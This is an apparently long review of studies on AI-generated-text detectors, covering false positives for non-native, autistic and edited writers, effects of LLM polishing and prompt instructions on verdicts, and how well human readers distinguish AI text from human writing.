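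Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to perplexity, which a second-language writer's narrower vocabulary tends to lower. The 18 essays that all seven detectors flagged had lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays.

To test this explanation, the researchers changed the vocabulary of both sets. They asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the average false positive rate (FPR) fell from 61% to 12%. They then asked it to simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, and the rate rose from 5% to 57%.

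ChatGPT reworded both sets of essays, so if the detectors had been responding to ChatGPT's own habits, both rates should have gone up. The drop for the TOEFL essays therefore suggests that predictable vocabulary caused many of the original flags. The rise for the American essays is weaker evidence because it could have come from either the simpler words or ChatGPT's involvement.

Pangram, which sells a detector that was not among the seven, objects that the experiment counted essays reworded by an LLM as human. The objection affects whether the remaining flags were errors, but not the 61.3%, which comes from unaltered essays. It also makes the detectors look worse, since they flagged the reworded essays less often than the unaltered ones.

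The same weakness also let AI-written essays escape detection. Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 31 college application essays, and the detectors caught up to 100% of them. After ChatGPT rewrote the essays in more literary language, the highest detection rate was 13%.

The difference in perplexity may extend beyond test essays. Liang and colleagues examined the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference whose 2023 deadlines fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had slightly lower perplexity, even among papers with similar review scores. But the country where a researcher works is only a rough guide to their first language, and Liang and colleagues did not report how often detectors flagged these abstracts.

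### Detectors trained for a single exam

A detector can use perplexity without being biased in this way. Yang Jiang and colleagues (2024) built detectors for essays from the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate school, and found no bias against non-native speakers. They work at ETS, the testing organisation that runs the GRE. In a short video published by ETS, Jiang puts the detectors' accuracy at close to 100%.

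Hao (2026), one of Jiang's co-authors, points out in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* that exams are an easier setting because the questions and time limit are fixed and the testing organisation has thousands of essays that people wrote under supervision. Developers can therefore train a detector on some genuine answers to the same questions and measure its errors on others.

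Hao's own detectors for GRE essays use GPT-2, as most of the 2023 detectors did, to calculate the perplexity of the whole essay and of each sentence. A classifier then learns from labelled examples which combinations of these figures are typical of people and which of LLMs. If the human examples include non-native writers, the classifier can learn that an essay in simple English may still be written by a person. A ready-made detector with a fixed cut-off has not been adjusted in this way to the writers it will be used on.

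This approach is hard to copy in a classroom, where the assignments change and there may be few earlier essays for comparison. GRE candidates also plan to study at graduate level, so their English is probably better than that of many TOEFL candidates. Hao notes that these methods work well only when the LLM's output has had little or no editing by people.

### Czech, where learners' mistakes raise perplexity

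A second-language writer's mistakes raise perplexity, as scanning errors do, while a small vocabulary lowers it. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) found in *Different Time, Different Language* that the mistakes had the larger effect in Czech.

They measured entropy, the average surprise per word or word-piece, which rises and falls with perplexity. They mainly compared 450 essays by people who had studied Czech for at least two years with 450 essays of similar length by native-speaking schoolchildren. They also compared a small group of advanced learners with native speakers aged 16 to 18. The last three columns give the FPR of three detectors. The researchers trained the first two themselves, one on word frequencies and one by adapting RobeCzech, a Czech language model. The third, Plagramme, is a commercial product that they tested on at most 100 essays from each group.

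| Writers | Essays | Entropy | Word-frequency detector | RobeCzech detector | Plagramme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 450 | 3.48 | 8.7% | 32.6% | 2.0% |
| Native schoolchildren | 450 | 3.19 | 6.2% | 37.7% | 1.0% |
| Advanced learners | 29 | 2.97 | 24.1% | 75.9% | 0.0% |
| Native speakers, 16 to 18 | 29 | 2.85 | 24.1% | 66.2% | 3.5% |

In Czech, the learners' essays had higher entropy than the schoolchildren's, the reverse of the pattern in English. When Al Ali and colleagues measured Liang's essays the same way, the TOEFL essays averaged 2.5 and the American ones 2.99. They suggest that Czech differs because its words take many endings, which gives learners more chances to make mistakes.

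None of the three detectors consistently flagged learners more often than native speakers. But the RobeCzech detector wrongly flagged at least a third of the essays in every group. For Plagramme, the differences between groups were one or two essays.

An earlier version of the RobeCzech detector seemed biased against learners only because of how the files had been prepared. It flagged 47.6% of the learners' essays and 28.4% of the schoolchildren's, but the schoolchildren's files contained non-breaking spaces, special characters that look like ordinary spaces. When the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, the rate for the schoolchildren rose to 57.6%.

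In both Czech comparisons, the more advanced writers had lower entropy and the two home-made detectors flagged them more often. This suggests that, as learners improve, they lose the mistakes that make their writing look human before they gain a native speaker's range of vocabulary. If the same happens in English, perplexity detectors would be most likely to wrongly flag writers with correct but plain English, such as well-prepared test candidates. This is still a hypothesis, because each advanced group had only 29 essays.

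### American school essays

The largest test of the 2023 claim involves English learners in American schools. Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, combined three public collections of persuasive essays by students in grades 6 to 12. Of the 41,743 essays, 10,664 were by students their schools had classed as English-language learners. The researchers, who work for the security company Pindrop, ran the essays through 16 detectors whose code is public. They set each detector's threshold using a sample of student and LLM essays.

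Twelve of the 16 systems gave learners' essays a higher average score, meaning more AI-like. Large samples make even tiny differences statistically significant, so Stowe and colleagues also estimated how much learner status contributed to each system's mistakes, compared with gender, race, family income, essay length and perplexity. They counted a gap as meaningful only if it was statistically significant and learner status accounted for at least 5% of what their model explained. Only the first four systems in this table met both conditions.

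| System | AUROC | How much higher learners' essays scored | Weight of learner status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeTeCtive (MAGE version) | 0.477 | 0.180 | 79.1% |
| Ghostbuster | 0.667 | 0.143 | 6.5% |
| ZipPy | 0.262 | 0.135 | 14.8% |
| BiScope (Essay version) | 0.805 | 0.016 | 5.3% |
| Glimpse | 0.948 | 0.047 | 0.9% |
| Binoculars | 0.907 | 0.010 | 0.5% |
| Desklib | 0.994 | 0.001 | 0.04% |

The largest gaps came from systems that are unsuitable for student essays. ZipPy and this version of DeTeCtive had AUROCs below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Across all 16 systems, better detectors tended to be less biased, with a correlation of about −0.49.

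This analysis may understate the problem because it controls for perplexity. If detectors flag learners' essays for their low perplexity, the model will assign some of the gap to perplexity instead of to learner status. The score differences in the third column don't have this problem, and they are also small for the best detectors.

Stowe and colleagues also report that seven systems misclassified essays by non-White learners disproportionately often, compared with one system for White learners. But the study had 9,443 essays by non-White learners and 1,221 by White learners, and a gap of the same size is harder to detect in a smaller group. The seven-to-one contrast is therefore weaker evidence of racial bias than it appears.

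*BAID* (2025), a benchmark for bias in detectors, gives a less reassuring figure for Desklib. Basu, Zhang and Raheja, who work for Superhuman, the company behind the writing tool Grammarly, tested four detectors on about 4,000 essays by learners and 4,000 by other students. The essays came from one of the collections that Stowe and colleagues also used. They reported the share of human essays that each detector labelled human, so the FPR is 100% minus that share.

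| Detector | English learners flagged | Other students flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 23% | 15% |
| RADAR | 37% | 35% |

The other two, ZipPy and E5, flagged most of the essays by both groups.

The threshold is the most likely reason that Desklib's gap was 8 percentage points in one study and close to zero in the other. Basu and colleagues left every detector at its default setting. Stowe and colleagues chose a threshold using essays from the same source, and at that setting Desklib flagged only about 2% of human essays in their benchmark. With so few false positives, a large gap between groups is unlikely. But most people who use a detector don't choose its threshold, so the result at the default setting is closer to ordinary use.

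### Does the writer's level of English matter?

Most of these studies compare learners with everyone else. Li and Wan (2025), in *Who Writes What*, tried to separate learners by level. They took 5,138 short essays by 2,569 students, nearly all from Asian countries. The learners ranged from A2 to B2 on the Common European Framework, which runs from A1 (beginner) to C2 (most proficient). For each human essay, twelve LLMs wrote an essay in the character of a student with the same background and level.

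Students' English level affected the accuracy of all ten detectors in the study, but often not in the expected direction. Binoculars was about 95% accurate for learners at every level and 90% for native speakers. GLTR, an older perplexity-based method, was 84% accurate for A2 learners and 72% for native speakers.

These figures provide very little information about false accusations because they combine human and LLM essays. There were twelve LLM essays for every human one, so accuracy depends almost entirely on how many LLM essays a detector catches. A lower figure for native speakers could mean that LLMs imitating native speakers were harder to catch. Only 73 of the students were native speakers, which is a small group for comparison. Li and Wan conclude that detectors risk penalising some groups unfairly, but to test this they would need to report the FPR at each level.

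The evidence on advanced writers concerns researchers. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested several detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT. On the same texts, the false positive rate ranged from under 1% to nearly 100%. It was highest for detectors that relied on how predictable each word was and close to zero for those that compared likelihoods more cautiously. The choice of detector affected these writers' results far more than any feature of their English visible to a teacher or editor.

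### What current commercial products do

The seven products from 2023 have changed since then, and so have the figures for Liang's essays.

| Detector | Who ran the test | TOEFL essays flagged | American student essays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven detectors, March 2023 (average) | Liang and colleagues | 61.3% of 91 | 5.1% of 88 |
| Plagramme, 2025 | Al Ali and colleagues | 23.1% of 91 | 0% of 88 |
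| GPTZero 5.0 | GPTZero | 0% of 91 | 0% of 10,402, from another collection |

The Plagramme result is the most useful of the three for judging whether the gap persists, because university researchers ran the test on a modern product. They chose Plagramme because it had done well in an informal comparison, and the company gave them access. It flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23%), which is consistent with a true rate of about 16% to 33%. The best of the seven detectors tested in 2023 flagged 48%. Plagramme's result is a large improvement, but the gap between the two sets of writers is still wide.

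Perplexity doesn't seem to explain what remains. Al Ali and colleagues found almost no correlation between the entropy of an English essay and its Plagramme score. The detector may have learned other features that TOEFL essays share with LLM essays, such as a standard structure or a stock way of introducing examples, but nobody has tested this. The essays' short length could also contribute.

GPTZero was one of the original seven detectors, so it must have flagged at least 48% of the TOEFL essays in 2023. The company now reports no false positives on them, but with only 91 essays, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Its test also included 10,402 essays from PERSUADE 2.0, a collection that Stowe and colleagues also used. About 9% of the students in that collection are English learners. If the company's sample had the same mix, it contained about 945 essays by learners, and zero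 flags among them would put the true rate below about 0.3%.

This is a strong result if it holds on new essays. But both collections are public, and a detector trained or adjusted on them will have a lower error rate on them than on new essays. A low FPR also means little without the true positive rate (TPR), as the results of English-trained detectors on Kazakh showed.

Turnitin reports no statistically significant bias against English learners in its own test. It also found that its false positive rate was too high on documents under 300 words, and no longer checks them. According to *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026), Turnitin did find a significant difference between native and non-native writers in these short texts. The minimum length therefore seems to be an important part of what protects non-native writers. Turnitin's claim doesn't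 apply to short answers, which a teacher might still paste into a different detector.

Independent evidence on the leading products is more limited. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports very low FPRs for GPTZero and Pangram, but these are overall rates. If 5% of applicants wrote in a second language and a detector flagged 10% of their essays, this would add only half a percentage point to the overall FPR. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher-education think tank HEPI, cites a study in which a detector gave all 160 genuine student assignments a score of zero. That result is consistent with a true FPR of up to about 2%. HEPI concludes that the FPR varies widely between tools and samples and is highest for students who learned English later.

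### Posts by autistic writers

Some autistic students and academics, like second-language writers, say that detectors misjudge them. They report false accusations of using AI and blame their formal or repetitive style. Chambers and Kelley looked for detector bias against autistic writers in 59,947 Reddit posts, comparing posts from forums for autistic people with posts from general forums on similar personal subjects.

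The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. When the researchers cut all posts to exactly 300 words, so that length could not explain the gap, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to about five extra flags per thousand posts. Posts from the autism forums had slightly higher perplexity than the others, so perplexity doesn't explain the difference.

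OpenAI released the detector in 2019 to recognise the output of GPT-2. It was one of the seven in the 2023 experiment, but it is much older than the products schools use now. The study's labels are uncertain, since anyone can post in either kind of forum, and some posts date from after ChatGPT's release and may be LLM output. The result is a reason to test current detectors on autistic writers, but it is weak evidence of what such a test would find.

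### How much of the 2023 claim still holds

The claim still holds for English text and detectors that rely on simple perplexity with a fixed cut-off. These detectors are likely to flag many genuine essays like those in the TOEFL set. The claim also holds for at least one modern commercial product and for Desklib at its default setting, though the gap is much smaller. The evidence is strongest for intermediate learners. For advanced writers, the GRE detectors showed no bias, but the worst detectors in *Style as a Confound* flagged nearly every manuscript.

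AI detection is not inherently biased against non-native writers. Detectors trained on suitable essays for one exam showed no such bias, and in Czech, learners' writing had higher perplexity than native speakers'. It is still uncertain whether the best current products are fair to English learners, because most of the favourable figures come from the companies that sell them.

Even the reduced gap makes a flag less reliable for second-language students than for native speakers. If LLMs wrote one essay in ten and a detector caught 90% of those, about 70% of flags on second-language students would be wrong at Plagramme's 23.1% false-positive rate on the TOEFL essays. For native speakers, zero flags in 88 essays is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 3%, and even at 3%, only about 23% of flags would be wrong.

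## How editing and task instructions change a detector's verdict

Comparisons between native and non-native writers cannot isolate the effect of language, because the groups usually differ in other ways too, such as age and task in the 2023 experiment. A cleaner test changes one thing about how a text is produced and scores both versions. The author and subject stay the same, so they can't explain a change in score. Two studies from 2026 use this design. One compares human writing before and after professional editing, and the other compares LLM texts written to different instructions.

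### The same document before and after an editor

*Style as a Confound*, by Hyeonchu Park, Gahye Jeong and Bugeun Kim, uses 135,389 documents from 2018 to 2025 supplied by Wordvice, a company that edits English for non-native writers. Each document has the customer's version and the version returned by a native-speaking editor. About half were academic editing jobs, and more than a third were for admissions applications. The editors follow a 25-page guide that lets them change grammar, word choice and sentence structure but not meaning. They may use AI tools to check for mechanical errors but not to rewrite. In the median document, the editor's deletions and additions totaled 17.5% of the original's characters.

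Park and colleagues ran both versions through 13 detectors with public code. On the 104,752 pairs from 2018 to 2022, before LLM writing was common, they counted every flag as a false positive. These are eight of the 13:

| Detector | Type | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Word predictability | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
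| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Zero-shot | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | Zero-shot | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | Zero-shot | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | Zero-shot | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same edits made Fast-DetectGPT flag about six more documents per hundred and MAGE flag nine fewer. Paying for editing may therefore raise or lower an author's risk of a false accusation, depending on which detector a journal or university uses.

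A second table in the paper gives somewhat different rates for the same years. In it, MAGE's rate falls from 21.9% to 8.9% and Fast-DetectGPT's rises from 24.7% to 30.1%. Each detector's rate changes in the same direction in both tables, so the main finding holds, but the exact figures are uncertain.

The increases probably occur because editors remove mistakes and odd phrasing, which makes the words easier to predict. The decreases are harder to explain. MAGE may have learned to associate fluent academic English with human authors, but RoBERTa is also a trained classifier and its scores rose. The amount of editing affected the scores of both kinds of detector. MAGE's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.03 in the most lightly edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 in the most heavily edited fifth. Still, the amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation in any detector's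 score changes.

Because the collection is so large, Park and colleagues also measured each shift in standard deviations. Across all the years, the shift reached 0.2, the usual minimum for a small effect, for only seven of the 13 detectors. Three of those seven flagged nearly every document both before and after editing, and a fourth, BiScope, flagged almost none. For the other three, LastDE+, MAGE and RADAR, the shift also changed a noticeable number of verdicts. Fast-DetectGPT's shift was just below the threshold, at 0.18.

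### Why the rates run from 0% to 100%

The range of false positive rates depends heavily on where the researchers set the thresholds. They converted every detector's raw output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, without calibrating on human texts. For the detector that uses average log-probability, this meant flagging any text with a perplexity below about 148. The documents' average score corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, so the detector flagged 99.8% of them. A calibrated threshold would have given a far lower false positive rate.

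The Binoculars result also needs caution. A low Binoculars ratio indicates AI text, but the published conversion formula gives higher AI scores to higher ratios. Unless the researchers inverted the ratio first, their version would have labeled nearly all text human, including LLM text.

Park and colleagues argue that the changes in FPR don't depend on the threshold, because the same threshold applies to both versions of a document. That is true of the change in score, but the change in FPR does depend on the threshold, because FPR changes only when documents cross it. For example, FPR can't rise if the detector already flags every document.

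The study tested no commercial detectors, so it doesn't show how Turnitin, GPTZero or Pangram respond to professional editing. It also included no LLM texts edited in the same way, so it can't show whether such editing would help disguise them. Jeong works for Wordvice, which supplied the data and sells the editing service being studied.

The effects were smaller in documents from 2023 onwards. MAGE's average score fell by 0.13 after editing in documents from before 2023 and by 0.03 in later ones. Some customers may have smoothed their drafts with an LLM before sending them, leaving less for the editor to do, but the records don't show whether they did.

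### The same model and task under different instructions

Instructions also shape a text, since a strict template limits the choice of words and structure. The Russian benchmark CoAT could not separate this effect from the effect of origin, because the generating program changed along with the kind of task. For *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, the independent researcher Stanislav Kirichenko gave four LLMs (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nemotron 3 Ultra) the same 45 writing tasks in Russian. Each model wrote every article twice under each of three briefs: a neutral one, a strict editorial one, and one that told the model to avoid typical features of machine text.

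Kirichenko scored the 1,079 articles with four procedures. The last column shows how the scores changed when the model received a brief to avoid machine-like features instead of a neutral brief.

| Procedure | How it works | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Style index | Adds up countable features, with weights fixed in advance, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 1.8 points lower (less machine-like) |
| Trained classifier | Learns weights for the same features from labelled texts and gives a probability | 0.09 lower (less machine-like) |
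| Predictability | Measures average surprise under an open Russian language model | 0.11 higher (less machine-like) |
| LLM judge | Rates the text against written criteria, from 0 to 100 | 0.5 points higher (more machine-like) |

All four changes are statistically significant, so the procedures give conflicting directions. But the judge's scores are weak evidence. It gave about 86% of all texts one of two scores, and its three runs on the same text differed by 4.8 points on average, about nine times the size of the effect. The style index and the classifier use the same features, so their agreement counts as only one piece of evidence.

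The style index's features also gave conflicting results. Changes in formatting, such as headings and lists, lowered the index by 3.4 points, while changes in style raised it by 1.7. Without the formatting features, the articles written to avoid machine-like features score as 2.0 points more machine-like than the neutral ones.

The strict editorial brief raised the style index by 3.3 points and the classifier's probability by 0.05, compared with the neutral brief. It made no clear difference to predictability. People also write to strict briefs, so their scores might change in the same way, but Kirichenko changed the instructions only for LLMs.

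### Websites, repeated sentences and bold type

Kirichenko compared the LLM articles with 803 human texts published before 2022. The human texts came from websites and archives and the machine texts from LLM services, and no source supplied both. A classifier given only each document's source reached a median AUROC of 1.0000, compared with 0.9973 for a classifier that used 22 style features. At the default threshold, however, the source-only classifier typically labelled every human text from an unfamiliar website as machine-written.

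A detector can therefore do well on such a collection by recognising traces of where the texts came from. That does not help a teacher, who receives human and LLM essays through the same upload form.

One such trace was repeated sentences. Faulty extraction from web pages had duplicated sentences in some of the human texts, and 17 still had many repeats after cleaning, while none of the machine texts did. When Kirichenko lengthened 60 documents by repeating some of their sentences, 109 of the 464 verdicts from several versions of his classifier flipped, all to "human". He traced the flips to a feature that measures how much the similarity between neighbouring sentences varies. Identical neighbours sharply increase its value.

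Formatting marks also affected the verdict. Kirichenko removed the bold marks from one article by Nemotron, which cut the count of bold passages from 76 to zero. The cleaned text, 14,485 characters long, did not change, but the software that prepares texts for scoring now treated some lines as ordinary prose instead of headings. All six versions of the classifier that scored the article changed their verdict from machine to human, and the probability of machine origin fell from at least 0.97 to between 0.03 and 0.23.

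This example is a single document, and across all 60 documents in the test, removing or changing such marks flipped an average of 2.3% of verdicts. Still, the example shows that pasting an essay into a plain text box could change its score without changing a word.

### Formal and translated Russian prose

Kirichenko also measured how often the style classifier wrongly flagged particular kinds of human writing. He trained and tested it 18 times, leaving out a different group of texts each time.

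| Human texts | Documents | Median FPR | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific articles | 167 | 6.6% | 4.2% to 52.1% |
| Translated prose | 73 | 3.4% | 1.4% to 12.3% |
| News | 152 | 1.3% | 0% to 6.6% |

The median for all the human texts was 3.8%, so this classifier flagged formal scientific prose more often than the median and translations about as often. A rate of 3.8% among the 73 translations would be two or three documents, and all 73 came from a single source. The formal texts were all scientific articles, so the data can't show whether the formal style or the scientific content caused the extra flags.

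The highest rate came from a round in which the classifier was trained on very little variety of human writing. Kirichenko never trained it on scientific articles, news or translations. In most rounds, its human examples were marketing articles and free-form prose. When he also left out the marketing articles, the classifier flagged 52% of the scientific articles.

These rates are for a classifier that Kirichenko built for the study, not a product that schools use. He discloses that he worked alone, labelled the sources himself, contributed six of the human texts and owns the software behind the style index. He also worked out the details of the other three procedures after seeing the results of the first, so their disagreement is less conclusive than if he had planned the whole test in advance.

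### Human drafts polished by an LLM

A manuscript corrected by a human editor is still human writing by any common definition. If the editor is an LLM, people disagree about whether the text still counts as human writing, as they do for machine-translated text.

Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025), in *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, had ten LLMs polish 400 Arabic articles from 2020 or earlier, asking for changes to 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of each text. They then ran 100 of the articles through the commercial detector Originality.ai. It labelled 92 of the unpolished versions human, but only 12 after Mistral or Gemma 3 had been asked to change 10% of each text.

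The LLMs often changed far more than they were asked to. Almohaimeed and colleagues measured the overlap between the original and edited versions as the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. If each version has n distinct words and the LLM replaced k of them, the overlap is (n − k)/(n + k), which can be used to roughly estimate the share replaced.

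| Polished by | Overlap at "10%" | Words replaced (estimate) | Still labelled human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 6% | 90 of 100 |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 20% | 23 of 100 |
| Mistral | 65% | 21% | 12 of 100 |
| Llama 3 70B | 61% | 24% | 76 of 100 |
| Gemma 3 | 45% | 38% | 12 of 100 |

Gemma's version was a substantial rewrite, so the fall to 12 is weak evidence about the effect of light polishing. The choice of LLM matters as well as the amount of change, since Llama replaced slightly more words than Mistral but caused far fewer flags. The detector's results for 10% and 25% polishing are identical for all ten LLMs, which is unlikely if the researchers scored two separate sets of texts and may be a recording error.

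The same problem affects the high English figures in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. Jonathan Karr and colleagues found that neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After Gemini 3 Flash rewrote the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Karr and colleagues call these light edits, but they told the model to rewrite each abstract "to sound better and more human-like" and to make at least some changes, without limiting it to correcting grammar.

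Karr and colleagues note that if the rewritten abstracts count as AI text, Pangram missed 36% of them, but if they count as human work with assistance, 64% of the authors could face an accusation. A university that bans generative AI would treat the abstracts as AI text, while one that allows help with clarity would need evidence about the writing process that neither detector provides. Pangram labels scores just above 0.5, the threshold in this study, as moderate AI assistance, so some of the flags may be accurate.

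Detectors label far fewer LLM-edited texts "AI" when the LLM is given stricter instructions. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) examines conference policies that let reviewers polish their reviews with an LLM but not generate them. The researchers told LLMs to improve the grammar, flow and clarity of reviews from 2017 or earlier while keeping the content, and discarded any result more than 1.25 times as long as the original. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews "AI" and GPTZero labelled 3.4%, not counting verdicts of "mixed". The rates were similar for reviews translated by an LLM.

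When the prompt didn't tell the LLM to keep the content, or when the LLM also received the paper under review, it sometimes added new points, and the detectors labelled the results "AI" significantly more often. Some of those flags may be justified, since the LLM had gone beyond polishing. Saha and colleagues consider the policy unenforceable even with a false positive rate of 3%. NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews, so if every reviewer had polished with an LLM, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 2,250 reviews.

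A detector's makers can also build a policy on AI polishing into its threshold. Huang and colleagues trained a detector with separate classes for human, AI-polished and AI-generated text. They set its threshold on polished passages instead of untouched human ones, allowing it to call at most 0.1% of them AI-generated. Their public demo groups polished text with human text. On peer reviews, the detector labeled as AI-generated 90% to 100% of the LLM-written ones, none of the human ones and at most 3% of the polished ones, which is up to 30 times the limit they had set on their own passages.

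## People as judges of who or what wrote a text

A person, not a detector, made the mistaken claim in Sage's notice about tortured phrases. Teachers, editors and moderators also rely on their own reading, either alone or to check text that a detector has flagged. How reliable their judgment is depends heavily on the reader.

### Five practised readers and 300 articles

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) report the best result for human readers in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They paid freelancers to read 300 short non-fiction articles in English. Half came from eight American publications, including the New York Times and National Geographic. An LLM wrote the other half, one for each published article, from its title, subtitle, approximate length and publication. The readers saw no titles, so they could not easily match the pairs. They labelled each article as human-written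 or AI-generated, rated their confidence and explained their decision in a paragraph.

The articles came in five batches of 60. The LLM texts came from GPT-4o, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then GPT-4o with every sentence paraphrased, then o1-pro, a model that reasons at length before answering. In the last batch, o1-pro also had instructions for avoiding the usual signs of AI writing.

Five freelancers read the first batch. Four of them labeled 57% of the LLM articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written, which is close to guessing, although their average confidence was 4 out of 5. The fifth, who edited LLM text every day, got almost everything right.

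Russell and colleagues then looked for more readers like the fifth. They found ten professional editors and writers who often used LLMs and had edited LLM output, and tested them on five articles that had fooled most of the first group. Five of the ten passed, and four of those then labeled at least 90% of the first batch correctly. Russell and colleagues called these four and the earlier high scorer their "experts". Two of the experts used LLMs daily and three used them weekly.

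Six of the ten experienced candidates therefore failed the entrance test, though a test of five hard articles is noisy. One of the four weak readers also used ChatGPT daily, but not for writing. The study was designed to find how good people can be, so it does not show that frequent users are generally this accurate.

The experts' majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles, an o1-pro text mistaken for human. The first batch had helped to select the experts, so the other 240 articles, which include the error, are the fairer test. The vote flagged none of the 120 human articles among these as AI, which is consistent with a true false positive rate (FPR) of up to about 2.5%.

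| Judge | GPT-4o articles caught | Disguised o1-pro articles caught | Human articles flagged, all batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five experts | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Expert 2 | 97% | 87% | 12% |
| Expert 3 | 87% | 0% | 2% |
| Expert 4 | 90% | 100% | 6% |
| Pangram, version trained on disguised text | 100% | 97% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 47% | 0.7% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 7% | 1.3% |

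Pangram was the only detector that matched the five experts' vote. But a school usually has one reader per essay, and single experts were much less reliable. They wrongly flagged between 1.3% and 12% of human-written articles as AI-written, with an average of 5.6%. Expert 2 wrongly flagged nine of the 30 human articles in the Claude batch. Five readings of one article cost about $14, so few institutions could afford a vote on every submission.

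### What the experts noticed

Russell and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the experts' explanations by kind of clue. The experts cited vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%.

The experts noticed different things, which is probably why their vote did better than most of them did individually. One noticed that LLMs kept giving invented people the same names. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones. Another checked whether every quoted source spoke in the same voice. Others looked for examples in groups of three or for the construction "not only ... but also". The experts also looked for signs of human writing, such as a journalist repeating "says" where an LLM would switch to "notes" or "explains".

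The four weak readers relied on cruder versions of the same clues. They treated any rare or fancy word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which words LLMs overuse. They expected people to make fewer mistakes than LLMs, but the human articles contained more. They also took neutral prose for AI writing, which caused many of their false positives.

The experts also made mistakes despite knowing which words are typical of AI text. When they wrongly flagged a human article as AI-written, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because a journalist had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial".

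### Readers without practice

Most tests of ordinary readers give results close to those of the four weak ones. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which 4,600 people judged personal profiles and were right 50 to 52% of the time. Readers judging poems were right 46.6% of the time and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people, who could not reliably distinguish the output of any of six LLMs from human writing.

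A Japanese survey is more useful than average accuracy, which doesn't show how often readers suspect a human author. In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed 403 people eight comments on government policy, one written by a person and seven by different LLMs. Five of the eight are below.

| Author of the comment | Judged AI | Undecided | Judged human |
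|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 47.9% | 6.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-o1 | 25.6% | 15.1% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 42.7% | 12.9% | 44.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | 56.8% | 11.7% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 55.8% | 13.9% | 30.3% |

Zaitsu and colleagues write that only 31.5% of participants recognised the human comment, but their table gives 45.2%. The 31.5% is the share who mistook the Claude comment for human writing. Because the survey used only one human text, it shows that readers can misjudge human writing but can't show how often they do so in general.

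A classifier using grammatical patterns sorted the larger collection behind the survey with 99.8% accuracy. The readers therefore missed differences that software could measure, though all the human comments came from one government website, which may have made the texts easier to classify.

Practice with immediate correction helps people recognise AI-written text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o continue passages from a collection of Czech texts. They then showed 254 native speakers, mostly in their twenties, the real continuation beside the artificial one and asked which was human, so each wrong answer mislabelled both texts. Each person judged 17 pairs, with roughly 100 words per text. People who learned the answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who learned their results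 only at the end.

Without feedback, participants' most confident answers were the least accurate, with fewer than half correct. They also tended to pick the text they found easier to read as the human one, and they did better when GPT-4o's version was heavy with nouns, apparently because they expected AI to write stiffly. Feedback weakened both habits.

Other studies found similar expectations. In *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (2023), participants took spelling mistakes, emotion and the pronoun "I" as signs of a person, and a large vocabulary, a neutral tone and hard-to-read text as signs of AI. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers made 32 judgments of research abstracts that people had written without help. In 14 judgments they recognised the abstract as purely human, in 15 they called it human work with LLM edits, and in three they attributed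 it to an LLM alone. One participant blamed an LLM for "unnecessarily complicated phrases" that a person had written.

These expectations make some kinds of human writing look AI-generated. Formal scientific writing is neutral in tone, bad translations and garbled scans are hard to read, and thesauruses and text spinners produce unusual words. A language learner's spelling mistakes would make a text look human, unless software or an editor corrected them.

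### Translated, spun and second-language writing

The human-written articles in Russell and colleagues' study were all professionally written and proofread American journalism. The set had no machine-translated, scanned or spun text and no essays by students or learners of English. The experts' near-perfect vote therefore shows that they could separate LLM prose from good journalism, but the study did not test whether they could separate it from other stiff or formulaic prose.

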